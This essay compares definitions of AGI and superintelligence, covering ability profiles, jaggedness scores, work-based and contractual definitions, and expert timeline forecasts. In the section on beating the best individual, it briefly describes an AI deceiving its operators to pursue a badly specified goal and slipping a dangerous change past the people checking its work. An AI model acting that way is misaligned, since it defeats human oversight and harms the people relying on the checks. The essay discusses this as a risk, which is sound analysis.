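A profile above the median in all ten faculties would be roughly the median-human version of AGI, and this standard is harder to meet than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. But people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, the figure would be one person in eleven.

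The profile still requires combining scores within each faculty. Memory, for example, covers facts, events, skills and plans, and evaluators have to combine the results into one memory score. Burnell and colleagues suggest either adding up the task scores or using a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each question.

Burnell and colleagues also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about what counts as having an ability. Suppose an AI stores its notes in a file and searches them to answer questions about last month's meetings. Hendrycks and colleagues regard relying on search as a workaround that hides the lack of a real memory. Burnell and colleagues test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and measure how well it keeps track of information by any method. But they accept that a history test would no longer measure memory if the system could look up the answers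 online, and they want the people in the sample to have the same tools. Their approach seems better for deciding whether a system is as capable as a person, since people would also do worse without notebooks. The approach of Hendrycks and colleagues is more useful to an engineer who wants to know what to fix.

The framework has no results yet. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only of imaginary systems, and they say that good tests are still missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

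### Measuring jaggedness

Two systems can have the same average and very different profiles, so it would help to measure the unevenness itself. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to do it. (Meredith Ringel Morris also led the work on levels of AGI.) They start by converting each test result into a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the system and the human average:

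z = (system's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They then cap each z-score, for example at 3 and −3, so that one extreme strength doesn't dominate the result. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the capped z-scores. It is 0 if a system has the same z-score on every task.

The worked example uses two of Google's models and two tests. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the human average was 6.24 points, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, so its z-score is (13.2 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, the set of visual puzzles that preceded ARC-AGI-2, people averaged 64.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%.

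| Model | z-score, mathematics | z-score, visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the z-scores. It fell by about 0.6 from one model to the next because the newer model improved more at the puzzles, its weaker area.

The example also shows how much the index depends on the comparison group. Morris and colleagues treat the people who take the AIME as experts. If the comparison group were ordinary adults, Gemini's mathematics score would be much further above average, and both models would look more jagged. The cap can also make a system look less jagged than it is. A system 4 standard deviations above people in mathematics and 40 above them in translation would score 3 on both, so its index would be 0. The index therefore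 works best for systems whose abilities are fairly close to the human range, and may be of little use for superintelligence.

A low index doesn't show how capable a system is, since a system that is equally terrible at everything also scores 0. Morris and colleagues therefore use it alongside the "floor", the level a system reaches across all of its abilities, and they think of AGI as a floor with spikes above it. The floor also helps with the objection that any line between AGI and everything else is artificial because generality comes in degrees. A floor can rise gradually, as on the continuum Genewein and colleagues describe, but people can still draw a line on it if they don't expect a sudden change when a system crosses it. Morris and colleagues expect that a system with high enough spikes could transform society long before its floor reaches AGI.

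### Whether human tests work on machines

All of these measures assume that a test shows the same thing about a machine as it does about a person. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody has shown this. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse to measure, so a reading of zero wouldn't mean that it was dead.

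Their argument uses a standard model of test answers:

X = α + λξ + ε

X is the score on one question, ξ is the underlying ability the question is meant to measure, λ is how strongly that ability affects the score, α is a baseline for the question, and ε is everything else, including luck. A test has measurement invariance if two test takers with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. An arithmetic question about baseball scores may test only arithmetic in the United States, but in a country where few people know the rules it also tests knowledge of baseball, so comparing the two countries' scores would be a mistake. Sühr and colleagues argue that comparing people with AI is a mistake for the same reason, until someone checks that the questions work the same way for both.

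For questionnaires, the evidence supports their view. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on the cultural values of language models, describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Such questionnaires often ask about the same trait in opposite ways, for example with "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. The correlations between the two kinds of question ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for people, but from +0.61 to +0.81 for the models. The models tended to answer both kinds in the same way, and their scores reflected this habit more than any trait. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores didn't match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, and sometimes suggested the opposite.

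Unlike personality questionnaires, ability tests have right answers. A model that agrees with every statement can look outgoing on a questionnaire, but agreeing won't help it solve a new calculus problem. A speech test can show directly whether an AI can transcribe speech, even if the AI doesn't have the same hidden trait as a person.

The objection matters more when a test stands in for a wider ability. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, people choose the missing piece of a visual pattern. Psychologists treat it as a test of reasoning because most people can see the pattern without difficulty. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models of 2025 did worse than most people when they got the puzzles as images. When they got text descriptions instead, they scored 15 to 40 points higher, which was better than most people. A low score that would suggest weak reasoning in a person came mostly from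 weak vision in the models. The ten domains are therefore less separate than they look, because poor vision can lower a model's scores in reasoning, working memory and speed as well as in visual processing.

An AI tester needs more tests for each ability than a psychologist does. Human abilities are correlated, so a psychologist can learn a lot about someone from an hour of puzzles. A model's abilities may not be correlated in the same way, so a developer can't assume a short test will reveal as much about it. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still have to find out how a weakness in each faculty affects real work. Olawale Salaudeen co-wrote both *A Definition of AGI* and the paper by Sühr and colleagues. The two papers are compatible if a score only records what a system can do and isn't taken to imply a humanlike intelligence behind it.

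A list of abilities may also leave something out. The LessWrong forum post *a bad definition of agi* describes an AI that made a change on request and then, when asked whether the change was a good idea, answered roughly "absolutely not". The post compares this to a hairdresser who gives customers exactly the haircut they ask for and then tells them it looks awful. Its writer thinks language models lack something that most people have, but finds it hard to say what. Metacognition may cover part of it, as may what Burnell and colleagues call propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Their ten faculties don't include propensities, so an AI could have an excellent profile and still behave like the hairdresser.

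### Generality as efficient learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. The Chinese technology site Huxiu lists this as one of four incompatible definitions of AGI, alongside DeepMind's profiles, in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026).

Suppose two programs learn to play a new board game at expert level, one after fifty practice games and the other after fifty million. They would get the same score on a test of how well they play, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent, because it would probably also learn the next game quickly. This difference between skill and the ability to learn is a serious problem for any published list of abilities, because a developer with enough money can collect training examples for every item. The resulting system would do well on the list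 but might be unable to do anything else.

The ability-based definitions include learning but weight it differently. Learning is one of DeepMind's ten faculties. In Hendrycks's scheme, adaptation is worth one point, and the 10 points for long-term memory storage are mostly for retaining what a system has learned.

One difficulty with Chollet's definition is deciding how to count experience. A child who learns a game in an afternoon already has a brain that evolution shaped over millions of years, and a language model has already read more text than anyone could in a lifetime. Either can look efficient or inefficient, depending on how much of this background is counted. Learning efficiency also isn't what most users care about. Someone who needs a contract translated wants a good translation, however many examples the translator had to study.

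ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the puzzles, deals with the problem of experience by using games that nobody has seen before. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the test, describes the games in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* as a test of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), ARC Prize also warns that even a near-perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI.

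Learning quickly is also different from remembering what was learned. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra invented its own notation to handle unfamiliar environments, and did so more efficiently than the median human, but it threw the notation away after each task. Such a system could do very well on Chollet's measure and still get no points for long-term memory storage.

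## AGI as doing people's work, and the forecasts that use this definition

Some writers call a system AGI once it can do people's jobs, whatever its profile of abilities. Employers judge translators in a similar way, by the quality of their translations and rarely by a test of working memory. Many forecasters also prefer this definition, so small differences in how they describe the work can affect the dates that appear in headlines.

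### OpenAI's charter and the median co-worker

The best-known work-based definition of AGI, in OpenAI's 2018 charter, requires "highly autonomous" systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. "Highly autonomous" excludes a program that needs a person to check every step. But the charter doesn't specify how to measure "most". In an economy where 40 office workers earn $80,000 a year each and 60 people in physical jobs earn $40,000 each, an AI that outperformed only the office workers would outperform people in 40% of the jobs but 57% of the work, measured by pay.

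OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described AGI more modestly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI* quotes him in 2023 calling it "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a coworker". A year earlier, he had said AGI could do anything an employer would be happy for a remote co-worker to do at a computer, including learning to be a doctor or a very competent programmer.

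These two descriptions don't fit together well, because many people of median ability would struggle to get through medical school. Miessler raised a similar objection in *OpenAI’s Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means* (January 2023), guessing that a solid programmer, lawyer or scientist needs an IQ of about 120. The median is 100, and 120 is at about the 91st percentile. IQ is only a rough guide to job performance, but the gap is large. Miessler thought the more important part of Altman's idea was that an employer could train this co-worker to do anything.

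Some critics disliked the phrase "median human". Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called it "a bit offensive" to compare AI with median or average humans. His objection is to how executives talk about people, and it would apply to any definition based on a human average.

According to the technology news site The Decoder, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described AGI as a system that can generalise and take over human work in many areas. "Many areas" is easier to satisfy than the "most" in OpenAI's charter. Altman expected AI to take over average-quality services first, while human experts stayed ahead in their own fields. If he is right, AI would match his median co-worker well before it outperformed the experts.

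### A definition written into a contract

For several years, a great deal of money depended on what AGI meant. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Under their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that such an agreement needs something more concrete than the charter's definition. OpenAI stood to gain if AGI was declared early, and Microsoft if it was declared late.

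In December 2024 the technology publication The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under its terms, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits promised to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This threshold makes some sense as a way to protect investors, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay the full return, but much less as a definition of AGI. A company might earn $100 billion from a narrow program that designs drugs, and a very general system might never earn that much if competitors sold similar ones cheaply.

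In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. A panel can consider evidence beyond a profit figure, but its members still need a definition to judge by. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged.

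They dropped the arrangement two months later. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and that Microsoft will keep a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison takes the quoted phrase to mean that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder also reports that it has been removed. In the same month, OpenAI published new principles that put less weight on AGI than its 2018 charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

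### Ability, price and law

A work-based definition is attractive mainly because people can see whether work gets done. Employers already keep records of how long a job takes, what it costs and how often someone has to redo it. The definition also avoids most of the doubts about giving human psychological tests to machines, since a tax return is correct or incorrect whoever fills it in. A job also requires abilities to work together. An AI accountant that was excellent at arithmetic but had no memory of last month would soon make mistakes.

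Many of AGI's consequences would also come through work. Wages and tax revenue depend on what machines can do for employers, and only indirectly on their laboratory test scores. METR's paper setting out its own work-based definition also discusses employment.

But METR also notes that the effect on jobs depends on how quickly people adopt AI and on legal barriers to automation, as well as on what the AI can do. Suppose a program reads X-rays as well as a radiologist, but only one of two countries lets hospitals use it without a doctor's signature. Radiologists might lose their jobs in that country and keep them in the other. If AGI meant AI that has taken over most jobs, the same software could be AGI in one country but not in another. Price has a similar effect, because an AI lawyer that cost $10,000 an hour would replace almost nobody, however good its advice.

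The charter avoids most of this by requiring AI to outperform people, whether or not anyone uses it. But that gives up some of the original attraction, because if hospitals can't legally use the program, there are no employment records to check and someone has to test it instead.

Another problem with defining AGI by economic value is that AI changes the value of the work it does. If people now spend $10 billion a year on translation and AI cuts the price by 99%, the same translations would cost $100 million. If tasks are weighted by spending at the time, AI's mastery of translation would count for less as translation got cheaper. Forecasters can avoid this by fixing the list of tasks, and their value, at a particular date.

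Some economic definitions are even further from ability. METR mentions one, which it traces to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that requires world GDP to grow by 10% a year, fast enough to double in a little over seven years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, treats technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate forecasting targets. Since the charter defines AGI by capability and the growth target measures transformation, the two could be met decades apart even if everyone agreed on how good AI would become.

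### Every task or every occupation

A survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023 is the clearest example of how wording affects a forecast. The group asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences about two milestones: "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. It told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

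Researchers at AI Impacts fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2047 for every task and in 2116 for every occupation. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060 and 2164.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Yet the survey's date for occupations was 69 years later than its date for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the gap by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment, but respondents were instructed to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones. A more likely explanation is that "task" made people think of something short and well defined, while "occupation" made them think of a surgeon or a teacher with a whole day's responsibilities.

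Estimates for the same milestone could shift by ten to fifteen years depending on how the question was asked. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the chance of reaching the milestone by given years, and others for the years by which the chance would reach given levels. Someone with a settled view should give matching answers to both. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) takes the discrepancy as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about forecasting AGI. That seems fair, since people can publish AI research without having a view on what AI will be able to do decades from now.

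Previous summary charts of the survey showed only the forecast for tasks, which was earlier than the one for occupations. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations, and showing how much respondents disagreed. Combining them is reasonable because both questions describe nearly the same event.

In an early 2026 report, RAND still called this the most recent large expert survey. The survey recorded researchers' views from about a year after ChatGPT came out, and AI had advanced a great deal since then.

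### A milestone set at the 90th percentile

A smaller group of experts has answered a more precise question since. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel that includes AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

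- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with how well people performed in 2025.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Fixing human performance at 2025 keeps the bar from rising, as the 2010 condition does in Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI. The cost limit rules out absurdly expensive systems, but an AGI could still be too expensive for most employers. If a lawyer costs $100 an hour, the AI could cost $500 for the same work and still qualify.

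The word "every" makes the definition strict, because a single occupation in which the AI falls short is enough to delay AGI. But the definition allows the AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. Every office might still need somebody to do those tasks, so AGI in this sense would not necessarily put an entire profession out of work.

The panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, which could be some time after it arrived if the evidence was mixed. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

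People often leave out the assumption when they quote these years. Multiplying by 80% removes it:

| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 if we draw a straight line between the last two rows. This estimate is rough because it multiplies the medians of two different sets of answers. Still, "even odds by the late 2050s" summarises the experts' forecast better than "AGI in 2050".

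A footnote in the same article describes the milestone differently, as AI that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This requires a higher level of performance than the 90th percentile, but covering the vast majority of tasks is easier than covering every occupation. A journalist who used the footnote's description would therefore misreport what the panel's dates refer to.

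There is also some evidence that the panel expected slow progress. Its median forecasts were that, by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability software tasks that take a human expert between 3 and 4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This makes the panel's later dates look a little less secure, although its AGI would also have to master occupations besides software.

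Another of the panel's questions offered three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a forum post, argues that even the slowest scenario described something close to AGI, which left no suitable choice for someone who expected much less progress. The AGI question doesn't have this fault because panelists could give any probability and any year.

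### Metaculus's lists of tests

Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, uses specific tests instead of occupations. Its question about a "weakly general" AI requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass for human in a text conversation
- score at least 90% on a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam
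- explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The question about a stronger system uses harder tests. The AI has to pass for human during two hours of hostile questioning, answer exam questions across dozens of subjects, solve programming problems, and use a robot body to assemble a complicated model car.

Tests like these make it fairly easy to decide whether a forecast came true, but they are only loosely related to work. A system could pass all four of the weaker tests and still be useless to an employer, and an AI that could do every office job would fail the stronger set if it had no robot to build the car. According to RAND's report, forecasts for thresholds of this kind had moved from about fifty years away to about five as of 2025, even when the thresholds included robotics.

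### AI that beats the top experts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone called top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. It also describes TED-AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which is a slightly different condition because an AI might replace every office worker without matching the world's best mathematician.

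Lifland and colleagues base their forecast mainly on an estimate from METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. They now expect that in 2027 an AI will be able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers. Faster research would then lead to TED-AI.

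Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that this last step would be so quick. METR's evidence is about automating AI research, but TED-AI also has to match top experts in fields such as medicine and law, where progress may depend on collecting data that AI researchers don't have. If someone already expected a bottleneck there, faster AI research gives them no reason to change their mind.

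Tadepalli also questions the size of the speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times faster with AI. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models, which is hard to believe. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of an older model, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. More computing power for experiments could explain much of the remaining acceleration. These are good reasons to doubt the high end of the 35–65% range, but the objection about other fields matters more for TED-AI because it would apply even if METR's estimate were right.

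The AI Futures Project has defined AGI as TED-AI in some of its charts, while Tadepalli calls the same milestone superintelligence. A reader could therefore find the same forecast described as "AGI by 2028" in one place and "superintelligence by 2028" in another.

### Why the dates can't be pooled

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 | No major disruption to science |
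| 2023 survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 | No major disruption to science |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 50% by 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 50% by 2047 | It happens before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

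The year 2047 appears twice in the table by coincidence. The 2023 survey's date covers every task, including physical ones, while the superforecasters' date covers only non-physical work and assumes that AGI arrives this century. An average of dates like these would not be a forecast of any one event.

Forecasts for different milestones can still limit each other. If every system that reaches a hard milestone also reaches an easier one, the easier one must be at least as likely by any given year. TED-AI is at least roughly as hard as the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone, because top experts are better than professionals at the 90th percentile. Lifland and colleagues should therefore consider the institute's milestone at least about as likely as TED-AI before 2028. The institute's experts gave that milestone only a 20% chance by 2039.

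Wording explains little of that gap, since the harder milestone has the earlier date. Some of it may come from the institute's extra requirements, because a company could build TED-AI without selling it. The panel also answered six months earlier, before METR's estimate for Anthropic. But much of the gap is probably a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve. RAND's report also finds that experts who share a definition and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Forecasts can also change quickly. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's median date for AI that could take over all of a company's coding was mid-2032. By November 2026, Lifland expected that in 2027 AI would replace the company's researchers too.

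### Dates for a median-human AGI

None of the forecasts in the table uses the median human, but the IBTimes UK article says that the consulting firm McKinsey expected AI to perform at the median human level by 2030. McKinsey made that prediction in 2023, before the institute's milestone for the top tenth of professionals existed, so the gap between the two dates is not a reliable estimate of how long AI takes to get from the median to the 90th percentile.

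An AI that beat 90th-percentile professionals in every office occupation would almost certainly outperform the median adult on most cognitive tasks. Anyone who accepts the expert panel's forecast should therefore give median-human AGI at least a 20% chance by 2039 and at least a 40% chance by 2050. Both probabilities could be far higher, because AI might pass the median adult many years before it passes those professionals.

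A definition of AGI that is met earlier also leaves a longer wait until ASI. The AI Futures Project defines ASI as an AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional. If the best humans are 10 points above the median professional on some scale of ability, ASI is 20 points above the best humans and 30 points above the median professional. At a steady pace, progress from the median professional to ASI would take 50% longer than progress from the best humans to ASI. If AI speeds up its own development, the difference in time is larger, because the extra 10 points come first, when progress is slowest. Defining AGI by the median adult, who is presumably less able than the median professional, would lengthen the wait further.

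Genewein and colleagues set AGI at the level of the median human and superintelligence at the level of an organisation of tens of thousands of experts, which leaves a wide interval between the two. Tadepalli's label has the opposite effect, because there is no interval if TED-AI counts as both AGI and superintelligence.

Claims about a fast "takeoff", meaning a rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to ASI, need a starting point. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that ASI would arrive within one year of the automation of coding, and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three. Suppose that AI passes the median human in 2025, matches the top experts in 2033 and becomes an ASI in 2035. A forecaster who defines AGI by the top experts could correctly say that ASI came two years after AGI, and one who defines it by the median human could correctly say ten, even though they agree about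 what happened.

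## ASI as beating the best person, an organisation or all of humanity

The end of a takeoff depends on definitions as much as its start does, because writers disagree about what an ASI has to beat. Some compare it with the best individual in each field, some with a large organisation, and a few with all of humanity working together. A system that outperforms every individual mathematician, novelist and lawyer would be an ASI by the first standard. It would also have to develop drugs better than an entire pharmaceutical company to meet the second, and better than all the world's medical workers working together to meet the third.

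### The best individual

Bostrom's 1998 definition required a machine to be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* kept the comparison with the best humans but no longer required superiority in practically every field. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, a forum post, quotes the later definition as "intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds" across many very general domains. A system far ahead of everyone in science, engineering and strategy but very bad at comedy and diplomacy might meet the 2014 definition but not the 1998 one.

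At the top level in the scheme of Morris and colleagues, an ASI is a general system that outperforms 100% of humans. The definition doesn't include the word "greatly", so a narrow lead over the world's best on each task is enough. The level below requires the 99th percentile of skilled adults. In a profession with a million members, 10,000 people could still be better than an AI at that level, so the last step is larger than it looks. An ASI might also do things that no person can do, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals.

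Morris and colleagues expect many of the most extreme risks to appear at these top two levels. An AI that outperforms the people operating it might deceive them to reach a badly specified goal. This is a good reason to compare an ASI with individuals, because one engineer or a small team usually checks an AI's work, and the AI doesn't have to outperform the whole company to get a dangerous change past them.

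A campaign to ban superintelligence uses the same comparison. *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, describes superintelligence in its introduction as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Its website lists more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

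"All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone together. A law based on the first reading would apply once an AI was well ahead of the best individuals, while one based on the second might not apply until the AI was ahead of humanity's combined efforts, when a ban could be too late to help. The first reading is more natural and better fits the concerns listed in the introduction, such as economic obsolescence and loss of control, since these could arise long before an AI could outperform everyone together.

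Words like "greatly" and "significantly" leave the size of the lead open. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, is no more exact: AGI matches human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence goes far beyond it. The AI Futures Project is the exception, because it requires an ASI to exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. It measures these gaps in three steps:

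1. Imagine drawing an unlimited number of people from whatever process produced the profession, for example by sampling from parallel Earths.
2. Find the percentile that the AI would reach among them.
3. Convert that percentile into a number of standard deviations above the median, using a bell curve.

Suppose the best person in a field is one in a million, which is about 4.75 standard deviations above the median. An ASI would have to be another 9.5 standard deviations above that person, or about 14.3 above the median. On a bell curve, roughly one person in 5 × 10^45 would be that good. Earth has only about eight billion people, which is why the definition needs parallel Earths. The definition gives an exact number, but nobody could confirm that an AI had reached it, and nobody knows whether human ability would follow a bell curve that far out.

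The "median professional" in this definition is also hypothetical. It is the median a profession would have if everyone who takes the SAT trained for the job. Without this adjustment, the bar would be lower in selective professions. Theoretical physicists, for example, have already been through years of selection, so the gap between the median physicist and the best one may be fairly small, and doubling it would not add much.

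An earlier version measured the gap in doublings. If the best programmer is four times as good as the median one, that is two doublings, so an ASI would have to be four doublings above the best programmer, or 16 times as good. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) applied this to every cognitive task, whereas the newer version says "virtually all". It also described an ASI as roughly an extension of its superhuman AI researcher, which had to work 30 times faster than a company's best researcher and run in 30 times as many copies as the company had researchers. The definition therefore compared a large AI workforce with the best individual human.

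### A large organisation

One reason to compare an ASI with an organisation rather than a person is that some of the biggest intellectual achievements are the work of groups. Another is that people already have a sense of how powerful a big company or a country is. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, describes superintelligence as AI dramatically more capable than even AGI. They wrote that within ten years AI could conceivably be better than experts in most fields and perform "as much productive activity as one of today's largest corporations".

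Altman and his co-authors wanted an international authority, similar to the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect and restrict the most powerful AI projects while leaving weaker models alone. Their comparison with a corporation helps explain why they wanted one. But productive activity measures output, and a million copies of an adequate customer service program might produce as much as a large corporation without being cleverer than any of its employees. The definition therefore relies largely on its requirement of expert skill to distinguish superintelligence from such a system. The AI also only has to equal the corporation, whereas Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to reliably beat an organisation of experts.

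OpenAI used an organisation again in 2024, at the top of an internal scale with five levels:

1. Chatbots, which hold a conversation
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level
3. Agents, which take actions
4. Innovators, which help with invention
5. Organizations, which do the work of an organisation

OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company's systems were at the first level and close to the second, according to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), which relied on Bloomberg's reporting.

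*Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level* points out that many organisations run grocery shops, taxi companies or factories without employing anyone who has a PhD. An AI might therefore reach the fifth level without reaching the fourth, or even the second if that level means solving problems as well as someone with a doctorate. The post also notes that a system which only matched a human organisation might not be superintelligent. The objection is convincing. An AI that can run a taxi company is useful, but we can infer little about its intelligence from the label unless someone specifies which organisation it can replace.

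By 2026 OpenAI was again comparing AI with individual people. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports on a policy paper in which the company prepares for AI that can outperform the smartest humans. Within three years, OpenAI had compared its most advanced future systems with a giant corporation, an unspecified organisation and the smartest individuals.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares AI with both individuals and groups. He uses the term "powerful AI", rather than "superintelligence", for a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can do anything a person could do at a computer, including tasks that take weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei summarises this as a "country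 of geniuses in a datacenter".

He asks readers to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a country of 50 million such people suddenly appears, able to take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. The adviser would have to consider whether the country was hostile, who controlled it and what it would do to the economy. These concerns depend on how many geniuses there are and how fast they think, as well as how clever each one is, so a single Nobel-level mind in a computer, though remarkable, wouldn't be a national emergency.

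Amodei's "country of geniuses" describes what the AI would consist of, not an opponent it has to beat. He gives no task on which the AI must outperform an actual country, and real countries are not full of geniuses. The speed of physical processes would also limit some of the AI's abilities, because thinking faster doesn't make a laboratory experiment finish sooner.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a statistical test for beating a group. Evaluators sort tasks into families and compare the AI's scores with those of an "expert ensemble". For each family, they calculate:

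m = average lead / (standard deviation of the leads / √number of tasks)

The AI wins a family if m is at least some threshold, such as 2. Suppose it leads the experts by an average of 1 point on 100 tasks, with a standard deviation of 4. The bottom of the fraction is 4 / √100 = 0.4, so m is 2.5 and the AI wins. With 25 tasks and the same lead and standard deviation, m is 1.25 and it doesn't. The test shows whether a lead is likely to be real, but a tiny lead will pass if there are enough tasks. Passing is therefore closer to "outperforms" than to "greatly outperforms", although the top level of the scale also requires sustained self-improvement and near-perfect scores for coordination and embodiment.

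### Humanity's combined expertise

*Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, sets a higher bar than the open letter, even though Aguirre co-founded the institute that organised the letter. In the chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, he argues that terms for AI should mark the points where its effects on society change. His "full" AGI works at or above the level of top experts on essentially all cognitive tasks and can also learn new skills. No person can do this, so Aguirre compares it to the ten most capable people a reader can think of, combined into one who speaks 100 languages, never gets tired and works for less than the minimum wage.

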